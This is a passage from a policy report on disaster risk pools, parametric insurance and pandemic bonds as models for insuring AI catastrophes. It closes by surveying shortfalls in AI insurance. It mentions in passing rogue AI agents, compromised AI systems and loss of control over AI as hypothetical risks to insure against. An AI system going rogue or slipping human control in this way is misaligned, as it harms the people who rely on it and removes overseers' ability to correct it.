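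The drought also hurt ARC Ltd's finances, because it struck four neighbouring members in the same season. The company lost $38 million in 2024, when claims and costs came to 180 per cent of premiums. In March 2026 the rating agency Fitch downgraded it, citing volatile earnings (Wells (2026), in *Fitch downgrades ARC’s ratings on sustained earnings volatility*). Fitch still rated the insurer three notches higher than its finances alone justified, because it expected Britain and Germany to provide more capital if necessary. Those two governments also help to pay members' premiums and oversee how the company is run. For now, ARC depends so heavily on them that a change of policy in either country could hurt it as much as a drought.

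ARC Ltd.'s results improved in 2025. *ARC Ltd. posts largest profit since inception in 2025 at $13.5m* (Jain, 2026) also reports nine payouts worth $21.4 million. The claim of a record is doubtful, or uses a different measure, because Martinez-Diaz and colleagues put the company's net gain in 2014 at about $22 million.

Malawi received another $3.4 million for the 2024/25 season. Its standard policy paid $3.07 million, which the government planned to spend on food and cash for 69,179 households. Its anticipatory policy paid $311,037 for seeds and other supplies for about 3,255 households (Artemis' *ARC pays out $3.3m as Malawi’s parametric drought insurance triggers*). Foreign donors had supported the premium for the standard policy and funded the premium for the anticipatory one. African Risk Capacity's *Government of Malawi receives an insurance payout from ARC Group* (2025) announced both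 payouts together on 25 July, so it is hard to tell whether the anticipatory money came early.

Between its foundation and August 2024, ARC Ltd paid over $170 million in claims, according to African Risk Capacity's *Africa Risk Capacity Integrated Annual Report 2023* (2024). Payouts in 2025 brought the total to more than $190 million.

### The Pacific and South-East Asia

A forerunner programme arranged policies for Pacific governments, including Vanuatu's, for about three years before their own insurer, the Pacific Catastrophe Risk Insurance Company (PCRIC), took over. This let governments see how joint cover worked before anyone had to capitalise a company. An AI pool could begin the same way, with a few policies for a limited period, if reinsurers were willing to take the risk.

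PCRIC is based in the Cook Islands and began by covering cyclones, earthquakes and tsunamis. Like CCRIF, it lets governments decide how to spend a payout. Its members are spread over vast areas of ocean, which makes relief expensive. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues advised PCRIC to check whether its model fully accounts for the cost of reaching distant islands, which matters when a storm narrowly fails to trigger a payment. They also describe a plan by PCRIC and the Asian Development Bank for a regional source of contingent finance to help with losses the insurance does not cover.

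The Southeast Asia Disaster Risk Insurance Facility (SEADRIF) grew out of cooperation between ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, and China, Japan and South Korea. It therefore has the backing of some large, rich economies, while the Caribbean, African and Pacific pools had to look for capital outside their regions. SEADRIF set up its insurer in Singapore, and its first policy covered Laos against floods. With only one policyholder, it could not spread risk between countries, so it began as a regional institution that could become a pool later. An AI pool that started with only one or two buyers would have the same weakness, and its members would save little by joining at first.

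### The four pools compared

| | CCRIF | ARC | PCRIC | SEADRIF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Company in the Cayman Islands with separate portfolios | African Union agency under a treaty, with a mutual insurer in Bermuda | Company in the Cook Islands | Regional initiative with an insurer in Singapore |
| Main perils | Cyclones, earthquakes, extreme rain | Drought, cyclones, floods, epidemics | Cyclones, earthquakes, tsunamis | Floods |
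| Source of capital | Donor trust fund; members' fees; retained earnings | Interest-free loans from Britain and Germany | Donors | Donors, including Japan |
| Conditions on members | Report on spending within six months of a payout | Approved contingency plan and Certificate of Good Standing before buying cover | No spending plan in advance | Open to ASEAN states |
| Total paid | $483 million by September 2026 | More than $190 million by the end of 2025 | Far less than ARC; about $2 million to Vanuatu in 2015 under the forerunner programme | Far less than ARC |

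## How often does the payment miss the loss?

Calculating how often payouts fail to match losses requires a damage assessment after every disaster, including those for which a pool paid nothing. Few governments keep such records, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases and one evaluation of ARC. The cases show three causes of basis risk.

One cause is an index that measures the wrong thing. Malawi held drought contracts from the international market for four years before it joined ARC. Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, reports that the contracts used an index averaged over the whole country. Droughts struck parts of Malawi, but each time enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average from reaching the threshold for payment, so the contracts never paid.

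Another cause is a mistake in the model or its data, such as a wrong assumption about which crops farmers grow. The last cause is a high payment threshold, or attachment point, which a government accepts in exchange for cheaper cover. A damaging storm can then fall below the threshold even if every measurement is correct. This leaves the government short of cash, though insurers may say it got the cover it bought.

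A better index fixes the first cause and better data fixes the second, but only a larger premium fixes the third.

### Malawi's drought of 2015/16

Malawi paid $4.7 million for its 2015/16 ARC policy. The policy would pay out if the model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people and that relief would cost more than $58.58 million. Above that point, by Reeves's calculation, Malawi would receive about 27 per cent of the modelled cost, up to $30 million.

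A severe drought followed. The president declared an emergency in April 2016, and in May a national committee working with United Nations agencies estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. ARC's model put the number affected by drought at 20,594, and the policy paid nothing. The model also placed those people in two central districts, although the committee's field studies found the worst damage in the south.

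The government disputed the result. ARC found that the satellite rainfall data matched Malawi's rain gauges, then commissioned a Malawian university to survey farming households. According to Artemis' *African Risk Capacity in $8m parametric insurance payout to Malawi*, ARC explained that the model assumed maize that ripens in 120 to 140 days, but many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety, which has less time to recover if rain returns after a dry spell. Correcting the crop assumption raised the estimate from 20,594 people to about 2 million, triggering a payout of $8.1 million.

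ARC announced the payout in November 2016, and the money arrived in January 2017. Malawi's plan had assumed a payout in May, so that food distribution could start by August. The payout of $8.1 million was about 2 per cent of the $395 million that the government and its partners had estimated relief would cost.

African Risk Capacity maintains that the corrected model matched the drought's real effect on food supplies. That is hard to accept, because the corrected estimate of 2 million is less than a third of 6.5 million. Part of the gap was deliberate. Even with the crop corrected, the policy covered only hunger caused by that season's lack of rain. It left out people who were still recovering from the previous year's floods and drought, and people who could no longer afford maize after prices rose.

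The model had weaknesses besides the crop. ARC compared the season's rain with the median of the previous five years, most of which had been dry, so only two districts counted as abnormally dry. The model also did not account for the unusually high temperatures, which dry out crops faster. In an internal presentation quoted by Reeves, ARC called the case a "perfect storm", in which errors that normally cancel out had all skewed the result in the same direction.

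Reeves wrote for ActionAid, a charity that wants rich countries to stop promoting climate insurance, and ARC called its conclusions misguided. But ActionAid and ARC agree that the original result was badly wrong, mainly because of the crop assumption, and that the payment came late.

### An automatic contract that needed a vote

Accounts differ on how ARC decided to pay Malawi. ARC says that it corrected the data, all the members of ARC Ltd approved the amended policy, and the policy then paid according to its terms. It says the payout was neither negotiated nor a gift. A senior Malawian official told Reeves that ARC's secretariat had refused a review and that the government had to take its case to the board. In September 2016 a newspaper quoted the finance minister saying that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, about half the final amount. ARC confirmed to Reeves that it had no set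 procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay.

Even by ARC's own account, the insurer's owners voted to change a policy after the season it covered had ended. I would call that discretion, even if the reasons were good.

Such discretion is expensive. Reinsurers had priced the original version of the model, and *Five Years of Regional Risk Pooling* (Kramer, Rusconi and Glauber, 2020) reports that their contracts did not cover the revised payout, so ARC had to pay the $8.1 million itself. A pool is also likely to correct only underpayments, since members are unlikely to vote to take money back from a drought-stricken government that received too much. This would raise the average payout, and premiums would eventually have to rise too. Germany, one of ARC's two main funders, insisted publicly that the case must not become a precedent for negotiating payouts.

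Refusing to correct the mistake would have been worse for Malawi, which had paid for drought cover and then suffered a drought. It is better to agree on a correction procedure before anyone makes a claim. ARC has since adopted written principles for handling misses, and Kramer and colleagues suggest that each country's plan should set out the steps. An AI pool would need such a procedure even more, because AI systems change faster than maize varieties.

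### What the evaluation of ARC measured

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* by Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024), which the British government commissioned. They examined payment dates and spending plans for 19 payouts linked to 11 countries between 2020 and 2023, and held interviews and group discussions in Madagascar, Malawi and Mauritania.

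The evaluators recorded four of the 16 drought payouts as basis risk incidents, in Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritania and Niger, all in the 2021/22 season. They link that season's problem to a single American rainfall dataset that ARC relied on for most of its West African policies. One faulty source can therefore cause misses in several countries at once, even if their weather is different.

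The four payments came 117 to 255 days after the end of the season. The median for all 16 was 116 days, or 68 when the evaluators excluded the basis risk cases. ARC's target is 30 days from the trigger. Slow approval of spending plans caused much of the remaining delay.

The sample excludes every drought for which ARC paid nothing, so four in 16 is not ARC's miss rate.

The evaluators also compared payouts with the estimated cost of relief. In the 14 cases with enough information, the payout met 20 per cent of that cost on average, or 14 per cent without The Gambia, where the share was unusually high. In nine cases, it met 10 per cent or less. The shares are low partly because governments bought little cover, so they don't measure the model's accuracy.

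Kramer and colleagues came closer to testing the model itself by comparing modelled relief costs with historical ones, in a study that the World Food Programme funded on ARC's behalf. The two moved together reasonably well in Burkina Faso, Senegal, Zimbabwe and Kenya's rangelands. In many other places the match was weak or too uncertain to judge, and Ghana had only one year of data. Despite its good result, Burkina Faso had a basis risk incident in 2021/22.

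ARC can also get it right. In 2022 Malawi, by then back in the pool, received $14.2 million 38 days after the season ended.

### Jamaica's bond under Beryl and Melissa

Jamaica's $150 million catastrophe bond, which the World Bank issued in 2024, has a simpler trigger than ARC's policies. The trigger uses a storm's location and central pressure, the air pressure at the middle of the storm. Lower pressure generally means a stronger storm.

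CVF-V20's *Insights Financial Protection* (2024) explains that the bond divides Jamaica and the area around it into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. If a storm passes through a box with its central pressure at or below that box's threshold, Jamaica receives at least 30 per cent of the bond, or $45 million, and up to the full $150 million for stronger storms. If the threshold in one box were 955 millibars, for example, Jamaica would receive at least $45 million for a storm that crossed the box at 955 millibars and nothing for one that crossed at 956.

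Hurricane Beryl passed just off Jamaica's south coast in July 2024, and the prime minister declared the whole island a disaster area. Artemis reported a central pressure of 959 millibars as the storm brushed the coast, rising to 961 and then 965 as it weakened. Beryl crossed six of the 19 boxes in Jamaica's catastrophe bond, according to Insurance Journal, but its pressure did not fall low enough in any of them to trigger a payment. Robert Muir-Wood of the risk modelling firm Moody's said the reading was "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones" (Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024)). Had the pressure been that much lower, Jamaica would have received at least $45 million.

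The bond failed to pay for two reasons. Central pressure is only a rough guide to damage, which also depends on rain, the storm's size and what stands in its path. Price also influenced the thresholds. The Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica’s World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024), which criticises the bond, notes that governments have to weigh a bond's cost against its chance of paying out. Investors were already earning seven percentage points above the US Treasury rate, or about $10.5 million a year on $150 million, and would have wanted more for a bond that paid out more easily.

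Hurricane Melissa triggered the same bond in full in October 2025. AIR Worldwide, an outside firm, checked the storm's pressure and path against the bond's terms, and the World Bank (2025) announced the result on 7 November, less than two weeks after the storm. Jamaica had the money by December (You, *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*). The full payout of $150 million equalled only about 1.7 per cent of the World Bank's estimate of the physical damage, or less than 3 per cent with CCRIF's payments included.

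Jamaica then bought more cover through a 2026 bond, which provides $200 million over four years and again uses a grid, a pressure trigger and a minimum payout of 30 per cent (World Bank, *Case Study Jamaica 2026 Cat Bond*). The government had seen the trigger fail and succeed within 16 months, and evidently thought it worth keeping.

### Fiji's near miss

Cyclone Vaianu brought strong winds and serious flooding to western Fiji in early April 2026. The Pacific pool, PCRIC, said that the storm came close to the policy's thresholds but did not meet them, according to Artemis' *PCRIC issues parametric payouts to Fiji and Solomon Islands following recent cyclones*. PCRIC still gave Fiji 1.2 million Fijian dollars (about $545,000) as an *ex gratia* payment, which an insurer makes without being obliged to. Fiji's Ministry of Finance (2026) said that PCRIC's board had approved the money because of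 the hardship people had suffered.

Rain may explain part of the gap between payment and loss. DG ECHO's *Fiji* (2026), written while Vaianu was still approaching, attributed the storm's effects to heavy rain rather than wind. A trigger based mainly on wind would have missed much of that damage.

The Solomon Islands received $500,000 that month because Cyclone Maila had triggered their policy. Fiji received slightly more, even though its policy had not been triggered. The two policies may have differed in size and price, but the comparison illustrates the problem with paying after a near miss. If members come to expect such payments, they have less reason to pay for a lower threshold. They also cannot budget for them, because the board can refuse next time.

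### Why a miss can be worse than no insurance

Suppose a government has a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 in a given year. It can buy a parametric policy that has a 10 per cent chance of paying 50. The average payout is 5 a year, and the premium is one and a half times that, or 7.5. Seven in ten losses trigger the policy. The government therefore has a loss and receives a payment in 7 per cent of years. In 3 per cent of years it has a loss but receives no payment, and in another 3 per cent it receives a payment without a loss.

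| What happens | Chance | Result without insurance | Result with insurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss, policy pays | 7% | −100 | −57.5 |
| Loss, policy does not pay | 3% | −100 | −107.5 |
| No loss, policy pays | 3% | 0 | +42.5 |
| No loss, policy does not pay | 87% | 0 | −7.5 |
| Average | | −10 | −12.5 |

In most years with a loss, the policy helps a great deal. But the government's worst possible loss rises from 100 to 107.5, because it has also paid the premium. Ordinary indemnity cover that paid 50 after every loss, at the same premium, would limit the worst loss to 57.5.

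The economist Daniel Clarke used this feature to explain why demand for index insurance, another name for parametric cover, is often low. Buyers who hardly mind risk will refuse the policy because it costs more than it pays on average. Extremely cautious buyers will also refuse it, because they care most about the worst result, which the policy makes worse. Buyers in between may want some cover, but usually less than if it paid after every loss. Low demand can therefore be a sensible response to an unreliable product, and subsidies or better explanations will not make the product more reliable.

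Clarke and Ruth Vargas Hill examined ARC in 2013. As Reeves recounts, they assumed a premium of one and a half times the average payout, as in the example. At that price, policies that paid out more often than once in six years were worse value than giving the premium money directly to governments. Yet ARC's early members bought policies of that kind.

A pool could promise to cover every miss. In the example, paying an extra 50 in 3 per cent of years would cost 1.5 on average, or 2.25 with the same markup. The premium would rise from 7.5 to 9.75, and the worst result would improve from 107.5 to 59.75. A cautious government may find that well worth the price, but someone would have to verify the loss before the pool paid the extra 50, which would bring back the slow assessments that parametric cover was meant to avoid.

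### Why governments still buy it

Supporters of parametric cover accept that the payment will sometimes fail to match the loss, but argue that a government gets fast money and clear terms in return. The World Bank's Michael Bennett defended Jamaica's bond after Beryl by saying, "The parameter isn’t the fine print, it is the print." Investors can price a bond whose terms depend on public pressure readings, and neither they nor the government can dispute the damage afterwards. The bond's quick settlement after Melissa supports his argument.

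The case for speed is weaker in Africa. Kramer and colleagues found that, compared with slow emergency aid, ARC's benefits to poor households had probably exceeded its costs. But only one of the five ARC-funded responses that Ward and colleagues studied closely was faster than the usual response to a similar crisis.

Governments can also keep other money for losses the payment misses. Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection argued that Jamaica's wider arrangements gave it enough funding after Beryl, even though its catastrophe bond didn't pay (Artemis' *Jamaica’s disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*). Those arrangements included CCRIF, which did pay Jamaica for the storm. Malawi had much less in reserve in 2016. Its grain reserve was almost empty after the previous year's poor harvest, and in July its relief plan was still $304 million short.

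## What happened when parametric cover was tried for epidemics?

Epidemics are harder to insure than storms or droughts because they spread from country to country, and their final size depends on how quickly people report and contain them. Severe pandemics are also so rare that insurers have few past losses to learn from. An AI catastrophe could share all these features, so the record of epidemic insurance is probably the closest available test of AI cover.

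The main attempt was the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF). The World Bank launched it in 2016, after money was slow to reach West Africa during the Ebola epidemic of 2014. Its insurance ran from July 2017 to July 2020 and paid out once, for COVID-19.

### Cover that donors bought for the poorest countries

The PEF was not a sovereign risk pool, because the countries it protected neither owned it nor paid the premiums. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), it served the members of the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Australia, Germany, Japan and IDA provided the money. The fact sheet lists only those three governments as voting members of the steering body, although Haiti and Liberia also had seats.

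The PEF had two sources of money, which it called windows. The cash window held donations that the steering body could release within days at its discretion. The insurance window could pay up to $425 million if an outbreak met conditions fixed in advance. This cover came from catastrophe bonds and from swaps, contracts under which insurers received regular payments in return for promising to pay if the same conditions were met.

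The World Bank divided the cover into two classes:

| | Class A | Class B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases | Pandemic influenza, coronaviruses | Ebola, Marburg, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever |
| Maximum payout for a coronavirus | $45.84 million | $150 million |

No single disease could therefore trigger a payout of the full $425 million. A coronavirus could trigger at most $195.84 million, and Ebola at most the $150 million in Class B.

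Investors were keen to buy this unfamiliar risk. The World Bank (2017) reported that the bonds were 200 per cent oversubscribed.

### What had to happen before it paid

The World Bank chose the triggers with the World Health Organization (WHO), using past data on the covered diseases. AIR Worldwide, the firm that later checked Hurricane Melissa against Jamaica's bond, compared each outbreak with the triggers using WHO's figures. A coronavirus had to meet all of these conditions:

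| Condition | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Duration | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
| Cases | A running total of at least 250 |
| Deaths | At least 250 in countries eligible for World Bank lending |
| Spread | More than one country with at least 20 deaths each |
| Confirmation | More than 20 per cent of cases confirmed |
| Growth | Exponential growth in cases in countries eligible for World Bank lending |

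Class A had a higher threshold of more than 2,500 deaths, according to Next Finance. Middle-income countries such as China were eligible for lending, so deaths there counted even though China could not receive any of the money.

The growth condition took the longest to check. AIR compared one week's cases with the next week's and reported three days after the second week ended, so its result came more than two weeks after the start of the period it measured.

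Each condition had a plausible purpose. The spread condition, for instance, reserved the money for international outbreaks, and the confirmation condition guarded against totals made up mostly of suspected cases. But an outbreak had to meet every condition, so each one could only delay or prevent a payout. *Consider inequality*, an article written early in the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have qualified.

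### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo

An Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018. The first payout for Ebola was set at 30 per cent of Class B, or $45 million. Artemis' *Congo Ebola deaths rise, heightening pandemic cat bond risk* explains that this payout required more than 250 confirmed deaths and spread to another country. At least 20 people had to die in the second country.

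By December the death toll had passed 250. Artemis reported that 296 people had died and that the insurance had paid nothing because the disease had not spread abroad. By late July 2019 about 1,700 people had died in Congo. Uganda had recorded a few deaths, but fewer than 20, and the insurance window never paid for the outbreak.

The discretionary cash window did pay for two separate Ebola outbreaks. It sent $11.4 million for the first in 2018 and, at the Congolese government's request, $50 million to WHO and the UN children's agency UNICEF for the second, larger one in 2019. The $50 million was slightly more than the first insurance payout would have been.

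This failure differed from Malawi's in 2016, where the model used the wrong crop. Here the data showed a deadly epidemic, but the policy excluded it because too few people had died abroad. The World Bank had designed the insurance for outbreaks in several countries and the cash window for other outbreaks, so it could fairly say that the PEF had worked as planned. But the plan created an awkward incentive, because health workers who stop a disease at the border also prevent the insurance from paying, however much their effort costs.

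The triggers suited the epidemic that had inspired them, which spread across West Africa within months, much better than the next one, which stayed almost entirely in one country. Michael Bennett of the World Bank claimed that the PEF could have raised about $100 million by July 2014, three months before money on that scale began to flow, according to Reuters' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* (2017).

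### COVID-19

COVID-19 met every condition, but the process took months:

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2019 | Official start of the outbreak under the bonds' terms |
| 24 March 2020 | The 12-week minimum ended |
| 9 April | Earliest date on which AIR could have confirmed a payout |
| 16 April | AIR's report confirmed that the outbreak had met all the conditions |
| 27 April | The steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries |
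| 30 September | The last of the money had reached the recipients |

Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond?* gave the 9 April date in advance. The payout was then delayed by a week because cases in the relevant countries at first failed the growth test. WHO had already declared a pandemic in March.

The World Bank received $63.34 million from the swaps on 24 April and $132.51 million from the bonds on 15 May, according to its *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. It passed the money on as grants to fund things such as protective equipment, medicines and support for health workers. Each country's share depended on its population and reported cases, with extra weight for countries in conflict.

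AIR's confirmation came 107 days after the official start, compared with CCRIF's 14 days from storm to payment. Most of the delay came from the terms of the cover, since the 12-week minimum alone took up 84 of the 107 days.

### Did investors get the better deal?

Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums over the three years and the insurance paid out $195.84 million, so the poorest countries received $1.83 for every dollar of premium. In 2019 the bonds had seemed to heavily favor investors, who were collecting interest while Ebola spread in Congo.

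Bloomberg Markets' *Do Pandemic Bonds Work?* reports that investors received premiums of 6.9 per cent on the safer Class A bonds and 11.5 per cent on the riskier Class B bonds. Over three years, Class A bondholders would have earned about $47 million in premiums and lost $37.5 million of principal, leaving a small profit. Class B bondholders would have earned at most $33 million and lost their entire $95 million. Together, bondholders lost roughly $53 million, before counting the ordinary interest on their money.

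The price was not extreme for a new kind of risk, either. Artemis gives the expected loss on Class B as 7.74 per cent, so its investors charged about one and a half times the loss they expected. Across both classes, donors paid about eight cents a year per dollar of cover, which is more than Caribbean governments pay for cyclone cover and less than they pay for rainfall cover.

One payout in three years is weak evidence of whether the cover was good value in the long run. If COVID-19 had started a year later, donors would have paid the same premiums for no payout.

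### Too late and too little

The best-known critic of the bonds was Olga Jonas, a Harvard economist who had coordinated the World Bank's work on avian and pandemic influenza. She had hoped that the 2014 Ebola epidemic would persuade governments to build up local health services that could act early, but the Bank sold bonds instead. Before COVID-19 met the bonds' trigger, she said of it, "It waits for people to die." Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the Bank, called the PEF "an embarrassing mistake". Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) quote both in *The devil's in the detail* and reach a similarly negative verdict.

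Delay matters more in an epidemic than after a hurricane because the cost of containment keeps growing. Tacheva and colleagues cite two other critics, Ritchie and Plant, who used WHO's estimates for the 2014 Ebola epidemic to calculate that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month. The monthly cost had risen to $71 million three months later, and to $490 million a month after that. A fund that waits 12 weeks before checking its triggers could therefore miss the period when its money would do the most good.

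Mukesh Chawla, the Bank's senior adviser on pandemic financing, replied to Jonas and other critics in 2019. He said in Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out* that the PEF filled a gap between the first response to an outbreak and large-scale humanitarian aid. On this view, comparing the payout with the full cost of a pandemic is unfair because larger sums were supposed to follow.

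The Bank also pointed out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62 per cent of the world total, when COVID-19 met the conditions. That is a reasonable defence, because those countries still had time to prepare for most of their cases. But the percentage implies a world total of about 750,000 cases, which fits the end of March, and AIR did not announce the result until mid-April. Countries with few tests would also have missed many infections.

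Chawla's argument does not fit what happened with COVID-19, because the World Bank approved a larger sum, a $1.9 billion emergency package for developing countries, before the PEF's conditions were met. The insurance payout was about a tenth of that. It averaged $3.1 million per country, and no country could receive more than $15 million.

### Why there was no second issue

The World Bank let the bonds and swaps expire on 15 July 2020, in the middle of the pandemic, and closed the PEF in April 2021. The Bank's fact sheet gives no reason for not renewing the insurance. Tacheva and colleagues mention unsuccessful efforts to start a second version.

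Criticism probably played a large part in the World Bank's decision to shelve the PEF. The cover depended on donors, who would have had to defend another round of premiums after two years of bad publicity. The Devex opinion piece *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argued that the Bank should have improved the PEF instead.

Donors now rely more on decisions made during the outbreak. When Ebola spread across borders in Central and Eastern Africa in 2026, WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank administers, then approved up to $220.6 million, as allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026) reports. The board did not have to wait for 12 weeks to pass or for a set number of deaths. But up to $175.7 million of the package came from projects already under way, so most of it was not new money,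 whereas insurance would have brought in money from outside.

### African Risk Capacity's outbreak policy

ARC tried a smaller version. African finance ministers asked for it in 2015, and ARC began a pilot in Guinea and Uganda in September 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *Building resilient healthcare systems in Africa* (2023). Both countries had suffered epidemics.

ARC launched the finished policy in December 2022, with Senegal as its first buyer. African Risk Capacity (2022) lists Ebola, Marburg virus disease and meningitis as the insured diseases, though some other accounts add Lassa fever. Switzerland subsidised the premium, and the German reinsurer Munich Re led the reinsurance. Senegal's policy provided up to $5 million, according to Gavi's *Building resilient healthcare systems in Africa*.

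The trigger is simpler than the PEF's. For Ebola and Marburg it depends on the number of laboratory-confirmed cases, and for meningitis on how many districts have reached the alert or epidemic stage. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan) describes the policy's aim as rapid finance in the earliest stages of an epidemic. A government can therefore hope to be paid while an outbreak is still small and within its own borders.

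$5 million would cover little of the response to a large epidemic. But it equals WHO's estimate of the cost of the first month of an effective response to Ebola in 2014, when a small sum could have achieved a great deal.

### The difficulty of paying early

An early trigger is hard to base on case counts because the first counts in an outbreak are incomplete. Madhav and colleagues name this as a possible weakness of ARC's policy. Many small outbreaks also die out, so cover that pays at the first few cases would pay often and cost more. For this stage, they suggest that a yes-or-no test, such as whether a new virus is spreading steadily from person to person, may work better than a count.

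The insurer could also pay in steps, with a small sum on early evidence and more as the outbreak grows. A false alarm would then cost the insurer little. This could suit AI incidents too, since stopping a rogue AI agent is cheapest before anyone has measured the damage.

The insurer could also help pay for containment. A government that shuts down an infected market, or disconnects a compromised AI system from its hospitals, bears a cost immediately, and if it succeeds, the losses may never reach the attachment point. Covering part of that cost would reward the government for acting quickly, whereas the PEF's insurance paid only after containment had failed.

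Reporting is harder to get right because governments have reasons to hide an outbreak. Other countries may respond by closing their borders, and Madhav and colleagues note that this happened to South Africa after it reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19. They argue that quick and predictable money can encourage governments to look for outbreaks and report them. The PEF's insurance did little to encourage this, since a government that reported its first case still had to wait for 12 weeks and hundreds of deaths before the insurance could pay.

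Paying for reported cases might also tempt a government to exaggerate them. Requiring laboratory confirmation reduces that risk, but it penalises countries with few laboratories, which often need the money most. Using death counts likewise penalises countries where many people die without a diagnosis.

The company that built or runs an AI system may be the first to notice a failure. It would risk lawsuits and lost customers by reporting the failure, while the payout would go to governments. Fast payment would therefore do little to encourage the company to report, and the pool would need another way to get the information.

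## Which AI losses would insurers and national schemes leave uncovered?

The biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of insurance, but nobody sells that much. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that cover on that scale "just doesn’t exist on planet Earth". In the same October 2026 report, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers that specialise in AI put the companies' potential legal liabilities at tens of billions of dollars, and possibly hundreds of billions. These insurers benefit when AI looks dangerous, so their estimates may be high. But the cover on sale is small even compared with what one AI company has already agreed to pay in a single settlement.

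### How much cover is on sale

The reinsurer Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Other specialists offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 study by the think tank CSIS. OpenAI had secured about $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that its competitor Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. If an OpenAI model caused an accident with victims in 50 countries, $300 million would average $6 million per country.

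An AI company can also set up its own insurer, called a captive, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered doing so. A captive sets money aside for claims, but most of that money is still the company's own. Unless a reinsurer takes on part of the risk, victims of a very large accident could collect no more than they could without the captive.

In the document for its planned share offering, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cope with a catastrophe, as quoted by the National Law Review. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies selling shares routinely list everything that might go wrong. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The passage on insurance gives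 no estimate of the shortfall. Still, brokers give similar warnings, even though they would earn commission on any cover they could find.

Some people expect the insurance market to catch up with AI. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They pointed out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and expect a dedicated AI market to develop as the cyber insurance market did. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single business could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on safety standards. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so some optimism is natural. Yet even this report treats extreme risks, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or the loss of control over an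 AI system, as a separate problem, and suggests that they may need catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by AI developers.

Therefore, even if the optimists are right about ordinary AI insurance, they may still be wrong about catastrophes. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers had many moderate losses to learn from in that time.

### What insurers are taking out of their policies

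Most businesses don't have separate insurance for AI. If an AI system causes a loss, they hope their existing insurance will pay, although the policy may not mention AI. Insurers call this *silent cover*. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is covered this way. An old policy with broad wording may pay for a risk that nobody considered when setting the price, but the customer may learn what it covers only after a lawsuit.

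American insurers are now preparing to exclude AI explicitly. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 filings in 49 states by mid-2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups are involved. State regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests by April.

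Some exclusions are extremely broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business might then lose its cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury.

A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but many insurers with filings have not done so. AIG says it adopts the industry's standard forms automatically and has no current plan to apply the AI exclusion. The broker Marsh has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose AI exclusions. The filings therefore show what cover insurers could remove at the next renewal, but it is too early to tell how much they will remove.

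CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, which compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, cover is available for 13, limited for nine and excluded for 90. Counting combinations exaggerates the gap, because a business facing a patent claim needs one policy that covers patents, not eight. But the table includes some risks that no standard policy covers.

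Contracts with AI companies can also leave a country's banks, hospitals and ministries to bear losses themselves. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability, except for intellectual property claims, to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A hospital that pays $400,000 a year could recover no more than that, even if a faulty model did $20 million of damage. Large customers can try to negotiate, but they have few suppliers to choose from.

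RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) describes a similar mismatch between the rapid adoption of AI and a fragmented insurance market, and identifies five ways AI could cause losses to build up across different kinds of insurance. Insurers fear this buildup more than any single large claim. Trout and colleagues advise them, for now, to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the model. That may be necessary to keep insurers solvent, but it would remove cover for the accident most likely to overwhelm a small country.

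### What a national backstop would pay for

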